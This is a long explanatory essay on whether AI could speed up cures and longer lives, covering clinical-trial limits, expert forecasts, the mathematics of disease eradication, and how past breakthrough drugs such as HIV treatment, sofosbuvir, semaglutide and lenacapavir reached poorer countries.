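Amodei lists five things that limit what greater intelligence can achieve: the speed of the physical world, a lack of data, the inherent unpredictability of some systems, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects these limits to slow AI considerably at first, but thinks AI will later find ways around many of them. For example, cells would still take days to grow, but AI might devise a cell test to replace a much slower animal test.

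Amodei's 2024 estimate of about a year per drug relied mainly on new drugs working so well that their benefits would be obvious. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he puts more weight on reforming regulation. He says that a drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and warns that a surge of AI-designed candidates would overwhelm it. He wants regulators to set standards now for accepting AI predictions of toxicity and dosage. They could also allow simulated or previously collected data to replace some placebo patients, and develop surrogate endpoints for ageing.

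Teslo objects that a better drug makes a trial more likely to succeed, but does not make it much faster to recruit patients, treat them and wait for the outcome. She is right about the wait for slow benefits and side effects, but powerful drugs would make recruitment much quicker because larger effects can be detected with fewer deaths. A trial needs about 2,800 deaths among its participants to detect a 10 percent cut in the death rate, but only about 65 to detect a halving.

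Whether AI could replace a trial altogether depends on what remains uncertain. The Petrie-Flom Center says that laboratories can compare a near-copy of an existing biological medicine with the original so closely that another trial in patients may add little. By contrast, it says, a drug that acts on an untested mechanism in Alzheimer's disease still needs a trial, however high the confidence of a model's prediction. The first drugs against ageing would resemble the Alzheimer's case. Regulators would have good reason to trust a simulation only after its predictions had matched the results of many human trials, and for ageing those results do not exist.

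Biologists cannot yet reliably simulate even a single cell. McCarty notes that hundreds of genes in *E. coli*, the most studied of all microbes, have unknown functions. When scientists deleted one important gene in mice, about 40 percent died soon after birth and the rest appeared normal. Experiments are also slow, because human cells divide only about once a day and copying a piece of DNA into cells can take a week. McCarty shares much of Amodei's hope but thinks faster experiments and better measurements have to come first, because AI needs the data they would produce.

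The rapid progress of chatbots is a poor guide to how quickly AI could learn to predict the effects of drugs. Language models learned from billions of examples of finished text, and people could judge their answers in seconds. No comparable record exists of how human bodies respond to treatments over decades, and privacy laws would make one hard to assemble. Martin Borch Jensen, who founded the biotechnology company Gordian, argues in Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* that AI will get stuck on questions that require data nobody can produce at scale. AI could run huge numbers of parallel experiments on tissue and short-lived animals to help find promising treatments, but most animal results do not carry over to people.

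Early human trials may be the best stage to speed up, since they are short and provide the data that AI lacks. Teslo recommends Australia's system, in which most of these trials can start once an ethics committee approves them, without a separate review by the regulator. Industry leaders told her that patients there begin treatment about twice as quickly as in the United States.

Amodei's forecast depends heavily on how many rounds of human trials a treatment needs. He allows for "a few tries". A decade is long enough for several if each takes a year, but not quite long enough for one at rentosertib's pace. At that pace, most drugs available to patients by 2036 would have to be in human trials already or close to them. Working on many drugs in parallel would still produce cures for different diseases, but it would help less with ageing if, as de Grey expects, each generation of treatments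 has to improve on the last.

### What forecasters expect

Between 16 June and 7 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public how AI might affect health and wealth. They gave separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the median expert's forecast of US life expectancy in 2100 as 95 years if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow, compared with 79 in 2023.

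The higher figure is 55 years short of Amodei's 150. US life expectancy rose by about 13 years in the 77 years before 2023, and the rapid forecast implies a rise of about 16 years over the next 77. Under the Gompertz formula, reaching 95 would require cutting death rates about fourfold, while reaching 150 would require cutting them 400-fold. Olshansky expects that curing all fatal diseases would raise life expectancy to about 90, which is not far below 95. The median expert therefore seems to expect much better medicine but little slowing of ageing, although we can't tell from a median how many experts think far longer lives are possible.

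Almost all the forecasters expected life expectancy to rise between 2050 and 2100, but many thought richer Americans would gain more. The optimists expected AI to tackle the main causes of death in ways that most Americans could benefit from. Others pointed out that people in Monaco and San Marino already live longer, so the United States could improve simply by catching up.

The panel expected life satisfaction to change very little. On a scale from 0 to 10, the world average was 5.44 in 2025, and most median forecasts for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6, whether AI progress was slow or rapid. None was above 6.1. Forecasters noted that the average had barely moved during the 2008 financial crisis or the COVID-19 pandemic. Some also expected the wealth created by AI to be poorly shared, or feared a "crisis in human purpose". These forecasts are little guide to the value of a much longer life,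 since few people could have gained one by 2040.

The forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress differed much more for infectious disease. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expects them to kill 1.65 million in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Many forecasters doubted that AI-discovered treatments would be the main reason for any near-term fall in deaths, because they blamed the deaths on poverty and inadequate health systems. Several thought AI could save lives by making poor countries richer. But even with rapid progress, the median expert expects developing economies to grow by only about 6 percent in 2050, compared with 4.4 percent in 2025.

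## What it takes to eradicate an infectious disease

Even in the forecast for rapid AI progress, tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria remain far from eradication. A cure alone cannot eradicate a disease, because people often infect others before being treated, and one remaining source of infection can restart the spread. Penicillin has cured syphilis since the 1940s, yet millions of people still catch it every year.

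### The immunity threshold

Epidemiologists describe how easily an infection spreads with its *basic reproduction number*, R0. This is the average number of people one typical case infects when nobody is immune and nobody intervenes. If R0 is 5, one case leads to 5 more, then 25, then 125.

Suppose that a share p of the population is immune and that people mix at random. A case that would have infected R0 people now infects only

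R0 × (1 − p)

The outbreak shrinks if this number is below 1, which requires

p > 1 − 1/R0

Smallpox has an R0 of about 5, so its immunity threshold is 80 percent. At that level, four of the five people each case would have infected are immune, so each case produces only one more. Measles has an R0 of about 15, so its threshold is 93 percent.

Estimates of R0 depend heavily on their assumptions. *Extracting key information from historical data to quantify the transmission dynamics* (Nishiura, Brockmann and Eichner, 2008) compares two models of a 1967 smallpox outbreak in Nigeria. Assuming everyone was susceptible at the start gave an R0 of 1.1, while allowing for existing immunity gave 6.9. *Measles virus* gives an R0 of 12 to 18 for measles.

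Vaccines do not protect everyone who receives them. If a vaccine stops transmission in only a share E of recipients, the coverage needed rises to (1 − 1/R0)/E, according to *Herd Immunity* by Fine, Eames and Heymann. The table applies this formula to two hypothetical vaccines.

| Infection | R0 | Immunity needed | Coverage needed, 95% effective vaccine | Coverage needed, 85% effective vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
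| Smallpox | 5 | 80% | 84% | 94% |
| Smallpox, higher estimate | 6.9 | 86% | 90% | impossible |
| Measles | 15 | 93% | 98% | impossible |
| Measles, higher estimate | 18 | 94% | 99% | impossible |

Where the table says "impossible", the infection would keep spreading even if everyone had the vaccine. Extra doses can sometimes solve this problem. The standard oral polio vaccine protected Indian children poorly, so health workers gave some of them as many as 20 doses.

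People do not mix at random, and those who refuse vaccines often live near each other. A country with 95 percent immunity overall could still have a school where only 60 percent of the children are immune. If measles spread there with an R0 of 15, the first case would infect about six others.

Measles in the United States shows how little room for error there is. Contagion Live's *Reports Say US Loses Measles Elimination Status After 26 Years* (2026) reports that 92.4 percent of kindergarten children are vaccinated. With a vaccine that is 95 percent effective, about 88 percent of them are immune. If the whole country had that level of immunity, each infected person would infect nearly two others. In November 2026 the United States, Mexico and Bolivia lost their elimination status because one strain had circulated in each for at least 12 months, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia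 lose measles elimination status* (2026).

### Why smallpox and rinderpest could be eradicated

Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* lists three biological conditions for eradication that a 1997 workshop considered most important. Health workers need an intervention that stops transmission and a practical way to detect infections that could spread. The microbe should also depend on humans and have no other vertebrate host, although a disease with an animal host may still be eradicable if health workers can stop the infection in the animals too. In 1993 an international task force assessed more than 80 infections and judged only six eradicable.

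People have eradicated only two infections, smallpox and the cattle disease rinderpest, as *Schistosomiasis Elimination* notes. Smallpox infected only humans and caused a rash that villagers could recognize from a picture. The vaccine was cheap, and its freeze-dried form survived tropical heat. *Use of ‘eradication’ in HIV cure-related research* credits it with lifelong immunity, but Nishiura and colleagues report that it typically prevented the disease for only 12 to 28 years. That was long enough, because protection had to last only until the virus had no one left to infect.

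Because smallpox causes a visible rash, the eradication campaign did not have to vaccinate 80 percent of people everywhere. Nishiura and colleagues estimated that only about 24 percent of transmission took place before the rash appeared. If each case would normally infect six people, isolating every patient as soon as the rash appeared would cut that to 1.4. Immunity in 30 percent of the population would then be enough to stop the spread. In practice, health workers isolated the patients they found and vaccinated the people around them, a method known as ring vaccination. The last natural case was in 1977.

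Rinderpest infected cattle, buffalo and other hoofed animals, but it died out in wild herds once enough cattle were immune. One dose of vaccine protected a cow for life. By the 1990s, herders and local animal health workers could carry a heat-resistant version for weeks without refrigeration. Veterinarians last found the virus in 2001, in Kenya.

Measles meets the same biological conditions. Humans are its only lasting host, the rash is visible, and doctors have had a vaccine since 1963. But patients can spread the virus for about four days before the rash appears, and it is so contagious that tracing and isolating cases achieves much less than it did against smallpox.

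### Polio and Guinea worm

Governments committed to eradicating polio in 1988. Wild poliovirus now persists only in Afghanistan and Pakistan, where it is proving very hard to eliminate. Afghanistan had recorded 42 cases in 2026 by 23 October, compared with 21 in all of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). On 1 December, Herriman reported Pakistan's 11th case of the year, from the district of Khyber, in *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026* (2026). The programme will almost certainly miss its target of stopping wild transmission in 2026, a target given in WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

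Polio causes paralysis in only about 1 in 200 infections, so 53 cases mean that far more people were infected. Most infections go unseen, so vaccinators cannot trace the virus from patient to patient as they did with smallpox. They have to reach nearly every child, repeatedly, in places where that is dangerous or forbidden. Gunmen in Pakistan have killed vaccinators and the police guarding them, and the Taliban have restricted house-to-house vaccination in Afghanistan. Some families refuse the vaccine, and the CIA gave them a reason for suspicion in 2011, when it used a sham hepatitis vaccination campaign in its search for Osama bin Laden. Afghan officials blame this year's rise on the mass return of refugees from Pakistan.

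Oral polio vaccine can also cause outbreaks. It contains a weakened live virus, which vaccinated children can pass on. Where few people are immune, the virus may circulate long enough to regain its ability to paralyse. Wild type 2 polio disappeared in 1999, but vaccine-derived type 2 still causes outbreaks, which WHO aims to end by 2028. *Wild Poliovirus Transmission Persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan* (Bukhari, February 2026) lists these outbreaks and a shortage of money among the threats to eradication. Since 2021, health workers have used a redesigned oral vaccine whose virus is much less likely to become harmful again.

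People have nearly eliminated human cases of Guinea worm disease without a vaccine or a cure. People catch it by drinking water that contains tiny crustaceans carrying the larvae. About a year later, a worm up to a metre long emerges through the skin. If the patient puts the affected limb in a pond, the worm releases new larvae. Villagers can break this cycle by filtering their water and keeping patients out of ponds. Cases fell from about 3.5 million in 1986 to 10 in 2025, according to The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026).

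Experts thought that Guinea worm depended on humans until 2012, when health workers in Chad found it in large numbers of dogs, which may pick it up by eating raw fish or frogs. Villagers now also have to tie up dogs and bury fish waste. In November 2026, Alwihda Info's *Tchad : ver de Guinée au Moyen-Chari, une recrudescence des cas* reported that infections in animals were rising again in one Chadian province after several years of decline. As long as dogs carry the worm, a year without human cases would not mean that it was gone.

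### What better science could do for malaria, tuberculosis and HIV

The world tried to eradicate malaria between 1955 and 1969 and failed, partly because mosquitoes became resistant to the insecticide DDT. In parts of Africa, estimates of malaria's R0 exceed 100, which puts the immunity threshold above 99 percent. Today's vaccines cannot reach that level, since they protect children only partly and for a limited time. A better vaccine could still be decisive when combined with other measures. If bed nets and insecticides cut the number of people each case infects from 100 to 5, the threshold would fall to 80 percent.

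Researchers are also working on vaccines that would stop mosquitoes from picking up the parasite. Fine and colleagues point out that such a vaccine would protect the recipient's neighbours but not the recipient. Parents might reasonably hesitate to accept even a small risk of side effects for a child who gets no protection in return, so the vaccine would be easier to offer in combination with one that protects the child.

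A *gene drive* would change the mosquitoes instead. An ordinary gene passes to about half of an animal's offspring, but a gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. It can therefore spread even if it harms the mosquitoes. Some versions make females infertile, while others stop the parasite from developing. In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London used a gene drive to wipe out caged mosquito populations within 11 generations.

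Gene drives are especially promising for the last cases of malaria, because mosquitoes could carry the genetic change into villages that health workers cannot reach. But the drives would also spread into countries that had not agreed to them. Mosquitoes could evolve resistance, and several species transmit malaria, so one drive would not be enough. Getting political consent may be harder than developing a working drive. In August 2025, Burkina Faso's government ordered the research group Target Malaria to stop its work there shortly after the group released genetically modified mosquitoes, although these mosquitoes did not carry a gene drive.

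The main scientific obstacle to eradicating tuberculosis is latent infection. Perhaps a quarter of the world's people have caught the bacterium. Most never fall ill, but some fall ill decades later and infect others. Even a perfect vaccine for newborns would therefore take a lifetime to end the disease, unless doctors could also protect people who already carried the infection. The century-old BCG vaccine does little to prevent lung disease in adults. A newer candidate, M72/AS01E, roughly halved the number of cases among infected adults in one trial. Better drugs could shorten treatment, which usually takes four to six months, but clinics would still have to find the patients.

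People with HIV can pass it on for years without obvious symptoms, and they carry it for life. Long-acting drugs could still stop most transmission. In a 2024 trial of lenacapavir, an injection given twice a year, none of the 2,134 young women and girls who received it caught HIV. People whose treatment fully suppresses the virus do not pass it on through sex. Drugs could in principle bring new infections to zero without a cure, if people could get them and kept taking them. Control measures would have to continue until the last carrier had died or been cured, and that could take longer if people lived longer.

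Better science can also make vaccines easier to deliver. Researchers are testing a skin patch for measles vaccination, which would remove the need for a trained person to give an injection. Cheap vaccines that survive heat would help in war zones, because teams could work quickly when fighting paused. But a vaccine cannot help children whose parents refuse it because they distrust the people offering it, and using AI to design better vaccines will not necessarily make those people more trustworthy.

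### Who pays for the last cases

Everyone benefits from eradication, including people born long afterwards. The final campaign against smallpox cost about $300 million and has since saved the world more than $1 billion a year. But the benefits depend on complete success, because a programme that stops after removing 99.9 percent of cases may lose most of its gains.

The last cases of a disease are the most expensive to eliminate. Polio eradication has cost around $1 billion in a typical recent year, or nearly $20 million for each wild case recorded in 2026. Most of that money prevents cases that would return if vaccination stopped, so the cost per recorded case makes the programme look more wasteful than it is. Polio paralysed about 350,000 people in 1988.

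Whether the final push is worth the money depends on how much weight people give to future benefits. Suppose a disease costs $1 billion a year to control. At a discount rate of 3 percent, never having to pay that again is worth about $33 billion today, but at 7 percent it is worth only about $14 billion. If the campaign has an even chance of failing, both figures halve. Dowdle reports that the workshop participants could not settle whether to discount such benefits at all.

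Eradication often relies most on people who have little reason to take part. Most of the remaining cases are in poor or violent places, where parents may worry more about hunger, dirty water or the lack of a clinic. They can reasonably wonder why strangers keep arriving with drops for a disease they have never seen. Dowdle warns that local people may see such programmes as serving foreign donors, and that the programmes can divert staff from more urgent health problems. Rich countries also gain when the disease disappears, so they have good reason to respond to these concerns by paying for ordinary clinics along with the campaign.

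As vaccination succeeds, individuals also have less reason to vaccinate. When nearly everyone else is immune, an unvaccinated child is unlikely to meet the infection, while the cost and possible side effects of the vaccine remain. Fine and colleagues note that a self-interested parent would then prefer everyone else to vaccinate. If enough parents decline the vaccine, immunity falls below the threshold and the infection returns.

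### Why disease would not end altogether

"Universal disease eradication" cannot literally include cancer or heart disease. Most cancers begin when a person's own cells acquire harmful mutations, and most heart disease develops as arteries gradually clog, so neither has a chain of transmission to break. If doctors prevented every case for a century and then stopped, people would start falling ill again. Prevention would have to continue for as long as people had bodies like ours.

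Cancers caused by infections are a partial exception. Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes nearly all cervical cancer, and people are its only natural host. *From cervical cancer elimination to eradication of vaccine-type human papillomavirus* argues that the HPV types covered by vaccines meet the biological conditions for eradication, although nobody has yet worked out a full strategy or its cost. Eradicating these types would permanently prevent most cervical cancer, but not tumours with other causes.

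New infections would also keep spreading to people from animals. HIV came from chimpanzees, and mpox, a relative of smallpox, still circulates in African wildlife. Smallpox vaccination also protected people against mpox. Grant, Luong Nguyen and Breban (2020), in *Modelling human-to-human transmission of monkeypox*, argue that mpox has become more likely to spread between people as that immunity has faded.

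If smallpox returned, the same loss of immunity would make it far more dangerous than it was in the 1970s. A few high-security laboratories still hold the virus, and *Estimating the medical capacity required to administer mass prophylaxis* warns of an accidental or deliberate release. Destroying those stocks would not remove the danger completely. Canadian scientists announced in 2017 that they had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments ordered by mail.

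## How past breakthrough drugs reached the poor

Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796, 181 years before the last natural case. In his 2024 essay, Amodei guessed that perhaps half of the health benefits of treatments made possible by AI could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. Modern drugs have rarely spread that fast. HIV treatment took about 15 years to reach half of the people who needed it in poorer countries. By 2022, nine years after a highly effective cure for hepatitis C went on sale, only about a fifth of people with the disease had received it.

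A treatment may fail to reach poor patients because it costs too much, too few factories can make it, or there are no clinics and staff to deliver it. In the table, "widely used" means that a treatment reaches at least half of the people who need it.

| Treatment and launch year | Launch price | Estimated production cost | Time to wide use in poor countries | What narrowed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
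| HIV combination therapy, 1996 | $10,000–15,000 a year | at most $201 a year by 2003 | about 15 years | Indian generics, then foreign aid |
| Sofosbuvir for hepatitis C, 2013 | $84,000 a course | $68–136 a course | about 5 years in Egypt, not yet in most countries | licences, local generics, mass testing |
| Semaglutide for diabetes, 2017 | about $8,000 a year | $28–140 a year | not yet | patent expiry in 2026 |
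| Covid-19 vaccines, 2020 | about $3–20 a dose | about $1–3 a dose for mRNA vaccines | about a year in India, never in the poorest countries | more factories, donated doses |
| Casgevy for sickle cell disease, 2023 | $2.2 million, once | not public | not yet | nothing so far |
| Lenacapavir to prevent HIV, 2025 | $28,218 a year | $25–46 a year | not yet, but first generics after 17 months | licences signed before approval |

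Researchers usually estimate production costs from the prices of a drug's ingredients, then add manufacturing, tax and a profit margin. *Estimated Sustainable Cost-Based Prices for Diabetes Medicines* treats the total as the price to expect in a competitive market. The estimate excludes research costs, so it is a good guide to the cost of supplying one more patient but not to what a company must earn to develop its next drug.

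### HIV: cheap drugs, then money to deliver them

In 1996 doctors showed that a combination of three drugs could keep HIV under control, and American AIDS deaths fell by almost half the following year. Most people with the virus lived in countries that could not afford the treatment.

Patents kept triple therapy for AIDS expensive. A patent lets its owner stop others from making or selling an invention in a particular country, usually for 20 years from the application. Until 2005, India granted patents only on ways of making medicines, not on the medicines themselves, so Indian companies could legally copy drugs patented elsewhere. In February 2001 one of them, Cipla, offered the three-drug combination to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) for $350 a year. MSF's *AIDS Triple Therapy for Less than $1 a Day* (2001) gives the American price as about $10,400.

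The patent owners had already begun to offer discounts to a few African governments through *tiered pricing*, in which a company charges each country roughly what it can afford. Senegal negotiated a price of $1,008 to $1,821 a year, three to five times Cipla's offer to MSF.

Cipla's chairman said he would lose about $150 per patient at $350 and break even at $600, according to MSF's *Offer to Africa On AIDS Drug*. Yet MSF's *Untangling the Web of Price Reductions* (2003) shows that by April 2003 two other Indian companies were selling the same combination for $209 and $201, and the patent owners' lowest price had fallen to $727. Early estimates of what a drug must cost can therefore be much too high, because they leave out savings from competition and larger orders.

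Even at $201, few people got the drugs. At the end of 2003, only about 100,000 of the more than 4 million people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed treatment were getting it. The number rose quickly once donors paid for nurses and laboratories as well as pills. Most of the money came from the Global Fund, which began work in 2002, and PEPFAR, an American programme announced in 2003. Politics also delayed treatment in South Africa, where President Thabo Mbeki doubted that HIV caused AIDS. Harvard researchers estimated that his government's slowness to provide treatment caused more than 330,000 deaths.

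Later HIV drugs spread faster because buyers, clinics and generic manufacturers were already in place. Dolutegravir was approved in 2013, and a year later its owner licensed it to the Medicines Patent Pool, a UN-backed body that negotiates with patent owners and passes the rights to generic companies. By 2017 Indian companies were offering a daily pill containing dolutegravir and two older drugs for about $75 a year. The price later fell below $45, and about 19 million people in low-income countries now take the pill, according to i-Base's *First-line ART drops below US $45 a year for low-income countries*. Worldwide, 78 percent of the 40.9 million people with HIV are on treatment, and AIDS deaths fell from 1.3 million in 2010 to 570,000 in 2025 (Global Issues' *‘Perilous moment’ threatens to reverse years of gains in HIV/AIDS response* (2026)).

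### Hepatitis C: finding the patients

Sofosbuvir, from the American company Gilead, cures more than 90 percent of hepatitis C patients when combined with another drug, usually within 12 weeks. Gilead charged $84,000 a course in the United States and $900 in Egypt. In 2014 it also granted *voluntary licences*, which allow generic companies to make a patented drug on the owner's terms. The licences let Indian companies sell sofosbuvir in 91 countries, but not in Brazil or China, where millions of people were infected.

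A country left out of a voluntary licence can issue a *compulsory licence*, which allows a company to make or import a drug without the patent owner's consent, provided the owner is paid. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, TRIPS, permits this. Malaysia issued a compulsory licence for sofosbuvir in 2017, and Gilead added the country to its voluntary licence at about the same time. Compulsory licences help most in countries with their own drug industry. TRIPS originally required the goods to be mainly for the domestic market. Later rules allow manufacture for export, but only one shipment, from Canada to Rwanda in 2008, has been made under them.

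Egypt had one of the world's highest rates of hepatitis C, largely because earlier health campaigns had reused badly sterilized needles. It refused Gilead's patent, so local companies could make the drug, and the price of a course eventually fell below $100. To find patients, the government then tested almost 50 million people over seven months in 2018 and 2019. Egypt has treated about 4 million people in all.

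Many other countries could buy equally cheap drugs but did not test people on that scale. Hepatitis C can damage the liver for decades without obvious symptoms, and in 2022 nearly two-thirds of those infected did not know they had it. Price was the main barrier in 2014, but within a few years diagnosis had become the main barrier in much of the world.

### Covid-19: money could not buy doses that did not exist

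Covid-19 vaccines cost far less than most new drugs, and donors were willing to pay for them, but the first problem was supply. Governments had signed advance purchase agreements, which paid companies to expand production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. This made doses available sooner, but it also gave the buyers first claim on them. By late 2020, rich countries with 14 percent of the world's people had reserved about half of the doses on order.

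COVAX, an international scheme to share vaccines, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered a little under 1 billion. It relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer, and India halted exports when its own epidemic worsened that spring. Patents contributed little to this early shortage. Moderna had promised in October 2020 not to enforce its Covid-19 patents during the pandemic, but nobody else brought a copy of its vaccine to market in 2021. A rival would have needed specialized equipment, scarce ingredients and know-how that the patents did not contain.

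By the end of 2021, supply had improved and delivery was becoming the main problem. In December alone, poor countries turned down more than 100 million donated doses, mainly because the doses were too close to expiring to be used in time. Only about a third of people in low-income countries ever received a dose. Many had already caught the virus by then and had less to gain from vaccination.

### Semaglutide: waiting for the patent to expire

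Semaglutide, which Novo Nordisk sells as Ozempic for diabetes and Wegovy for obesity, reached most poor patients only through private pharmacies, if at all. Its price varies widely even among rich countries. *Adherence and Persistence with GLP-1-Based Therapies* gives Wegovy's monthly list price as $1,349 in the United States, $328 in Germany and $296 in the Netherlands. These prices differ far more than incomes do, so the gap owes more to how governments and insurers bargain than to what people can afford.

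The patent on semaglutide expired in India on 20 March 2026. By June at least 35 generic versions cost less than 3,000 rupees (about $32) a month (Mohan, *No longer just for the rich*, 2026). One buyer, a mechanic and petrol pump attendant in Mangaluru, spends about a tenth of his income on the drug. Monthly sales rose from 114,000 units in February to 434,000 in September, but growth had slowed by then (Business Standard, *Semaglutide mkt settles into steady growth six months after patent expiry*, 2026). Even if each unit went to a different person, September's sales would have reached only about 1 in 400 of the 180 million Indians who are obese or overweight.

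The price could fall further. At $32 a month, a year's supply sells for nearly $400, but making it costs an estimated $28 to $140. Most of the production cost is for the injection pen, at 30 cents to $2.50, while the drug in each dose costs 1 to 12 cents, according to Kresge in *Generic Ozempic could cost less than $3 a month, study shows*.

Novo Nordisk had never applied for a semaglutide patent in about 150 countries, including most of Africa, but those countries still lacked a cheap supply because the company's patents blocked generic production in the main manufacturing countries. *Generic semaglutide could cost just $40 a year* (Koehn, 2026) describes research that found generic injections could now be available by the end of 2026 in up to 162 countries, which are home to 47 percent of people with obesity. The researchers caution that regulators in each country must still approve the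 products and that many countries lack good distribution. Indian companies have begun to sell their versions in Latin America and Africa.

### Lenacapavir: planning for generics before approval

Gilead licensed lenacapavir, its twice-yearly injection against HIV, to six generic manufacturers in October 2024, eight months before American regulators approved it for prevention. The royalty-free licences cover 120 countries. One manufacturer, Dr. Reddy's, won tentative American approval for its version 16 months after the original was approved (Cullinan, *FDA Approves First Generic Of HIV Prevention Drug, Lenacapavir*, 2026). Tentative approval means that the drug meets the FDA's standards but cannot be sold in the United States while patents protect the original. The first generic shipment reached Zambia in November 2026, a year after Gilead's own product arrived in the region (The Global Fund,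 *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries*, 2026).

The generic injections cost $40 a year. Licences alone would not have produced that price so quickly, because a company has to build production lines before it knows how much it will sell. The Clinton Health Access Initiative's *2025 HIV Market Report* describes how donors reduced that risk. The Gates Foundation guaranteed sales for one manufacturer, while other groups gave money and technical help to Dr. Reddy's.

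Large orders greatly reduce the cost of lenacapavir's active ingredient. Each person needs about 2 grams a year, which would cost about $129 at the $64,480 per kilogram that *A Concise Process to Lenacapavir Sodium* reports from 2024 data. Fairhead, Fortunak and colleagues (2026), in *Generic Lenacapavir HIV Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis could be Produced for $25 Per Person*, estimate $6,340 to $8,921 per kilogram if manufacturers can count on supplying 2 million people, or $13 to $18 per person a year. Cheaper starting materials and a more efficient chemical process account for part of the fall.

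The licence does not cover Brazil, which hosted trials of the drug and whose government is considering a compulsory licence. The $40 price also excludes the four tablets that patients need over the first two days when they start the injections. Make Medicines Affordable's *Lenacapavir* (2026) warns that generic companies have little reason to make tablets that each patient needs only once. One company told campaigners it expected others to supply them, and another was still months away from applying for approval. Without the tablets, clinics could have plenty of cheap injections in 2027 but be unable to start new patients on them.

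Donors have also committed to buy far less than people need. The United States and the Global Fund plan to pay for 3 million person-years over three years, while UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV, estimates that 20 million people need preventive drugs. Fairhead and colleagues calculate from the trials that treating about 42 people for a year prevents one infection. At that rate, the planned purchases would prevent about 71,000 infections in total. Reaching 20 million people would prevent about 476,000 of the 1.2 million infections that now occur each year. Both figures assume that the people treated face the same risk as the trial volunteers, so they are probably too high for a programme that reaches a wider population.

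### When aid for clinics is cut

The United States halted most of its direct foreign aid in early 2025. International funding for HIV fell from $8.8 billion in 2024 to $7.3 billion in 2025, according to UNAIDS's *Global HIV response falters as reemergence looms* (2026). Drug prices did not rise sharply, so the following year is a fairly direct test of how much delivery matters.

CHAI's *HIV Market Impact Memo* (2026) compares national records for 2024 and 2025 from up to ten countries, depending on the measure. The number of people starting preventive pills fell by 42 percent, and the number of HIV tests by 12 percent. The number of adults on treatment held steady, but the number of children on treatment fell by 11 percent, or about 26,000.

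New diagnoses fell by 28 percent, more than twice as much as testing. A drop in infections could explain a little of this, but infections worldwide have been falling by only a few percent a year. A more convincing explanation, which CHAI drew from similar figures for early 2025, is that the cuts ended much of the outreach to the people most likely to be infected. AIDS deaths have not surged, but untreated HIV usually takes years to kill, so the missed diagnoses would not show up in the death figures yet.

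More damage may follow, because American funding for frontline health workers is due to fall by between 27 and 96 percent by 2028, depending on the country. The United States is also winding down the contract that covers much of the planning, storage and transport of medicines, and CHAI rates 11 of the 14 countries it assessed as at medium to critical risk. These cuts come as lenacapavir adds to clinics' work. Giving it to 20 million people would take at least 40 million HIV tests a year, because patients must test negative before each injection.

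### A pill, an injection or a cell therapy

If the first effective drug against ageing were a daily pill, price would be the main barrier until its patents expired. Generic companies already make pills in enormous quantities, so manufacturing would probably not delay access for long. Delivery would also be easier than for HIV or hepatitis C drugs in one respect, because people would not need a diagnostic test first. If the pill were safe enough to take without blood tests, shops could sell it.

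But even $45 a year might be too much for the pill, since that is about what low-income countries spent per person on all health care in 2021. Healthy people are also bad at taking daily medicine. The rollout of HIV-prevention pills began in 2015, but fewer than 1 million people in developing countries were taking them by 2020, according to *Recent Developments in HIV Antivirals*. Fear of stigma put many people off those pills. That would probably not be a problem for a pill against ageing, but people would still have to be willing to take it every day for decades without feeling any different.

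A yearly injection would largely avoid that problem, but manufacturing would be a more serious constraint at first. Sterile injections require specialized factories, and semaglutide's pens cost more than the drug inside them. According to Unitaid's *Generic lenacapavir set to expand access to HIV prevention in Zambia*, demand already far exceeded what Gilead could supply when Zambia received its first generic lenacapavir. The Covid-19 vaccination campaign offers hope that an initial shortage can be overcome, since more than 5 billion people had received at least one dose within about two years. But most countries treated Covid-19 as an emergency and might not make the same effort every year.

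A personalised cell therapy would face all three barriers, and the lack of hospitals would be the hardest to overcome. To treat sickle cell disease with Casgevy, doctors collect a patient's blood stem cells and send them to a factory for gene editing, which takes months. They then destroy the remaining bone marrow with chemotherapy, return the edited cells and keep the patient in hospital for several weeks. Most people with the disease live in sub-Saharan Africa, where very few hospitals can do this.

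Larger orders would also save less money on cell therapies than on pills, because each patient's cells are a separate batch. Costs can still come down. An Indian company launched a cell therapy for blood cancer in 2023 at about a tenth of the price of American equivalents, though it still cost tens of thousands of dollars.

Gene therapies that doctors can inject from a standard vial would be easier to distribute widely. One of these, Zolgensma, treats babies with a rare muscle-wasting disease and cost $2.1 million when it went on sale in 2019. Its manufacturer gave some doses away by lottery in countries where it was not yet approved. That price is a poor guide to what a treatment for ageing would cost, because Zolgensma's developer had to recover its spending from a few thousand patients rather than billions. The harder problem would be making enough of the modified viruses that carry the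 genes into cells. Nobody has produced them on anything like that scale.

### Does new technology always become cheap and universal?

Kurzweil has long argued, usually with mobile phones as his example, that only the rich can afford a new technology while it works badly, and that it costs almost nothing by the time it works well. His claim about price holds reasonably well for drugs. The price of HIV treatment fell from more than $10,000 a year to less than $45, and the wait for the first low-cost generics shrank from five years for the 1996 combination to 17 months for lenacapavir. But the expensive HIV drugs of 1996 already worked well, so people who had to wait for cheap ones went without treatment that could have saved their lives.

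The price of HIV drugs fell because of Indian patent law, a public campaign, and donors who promised to buy the generic versions. Treatments without that support can take much longer to reach the poor. Doctors first used insulin in 1922, and about half of the people with type 2 diabetes who need it still cannot get it.

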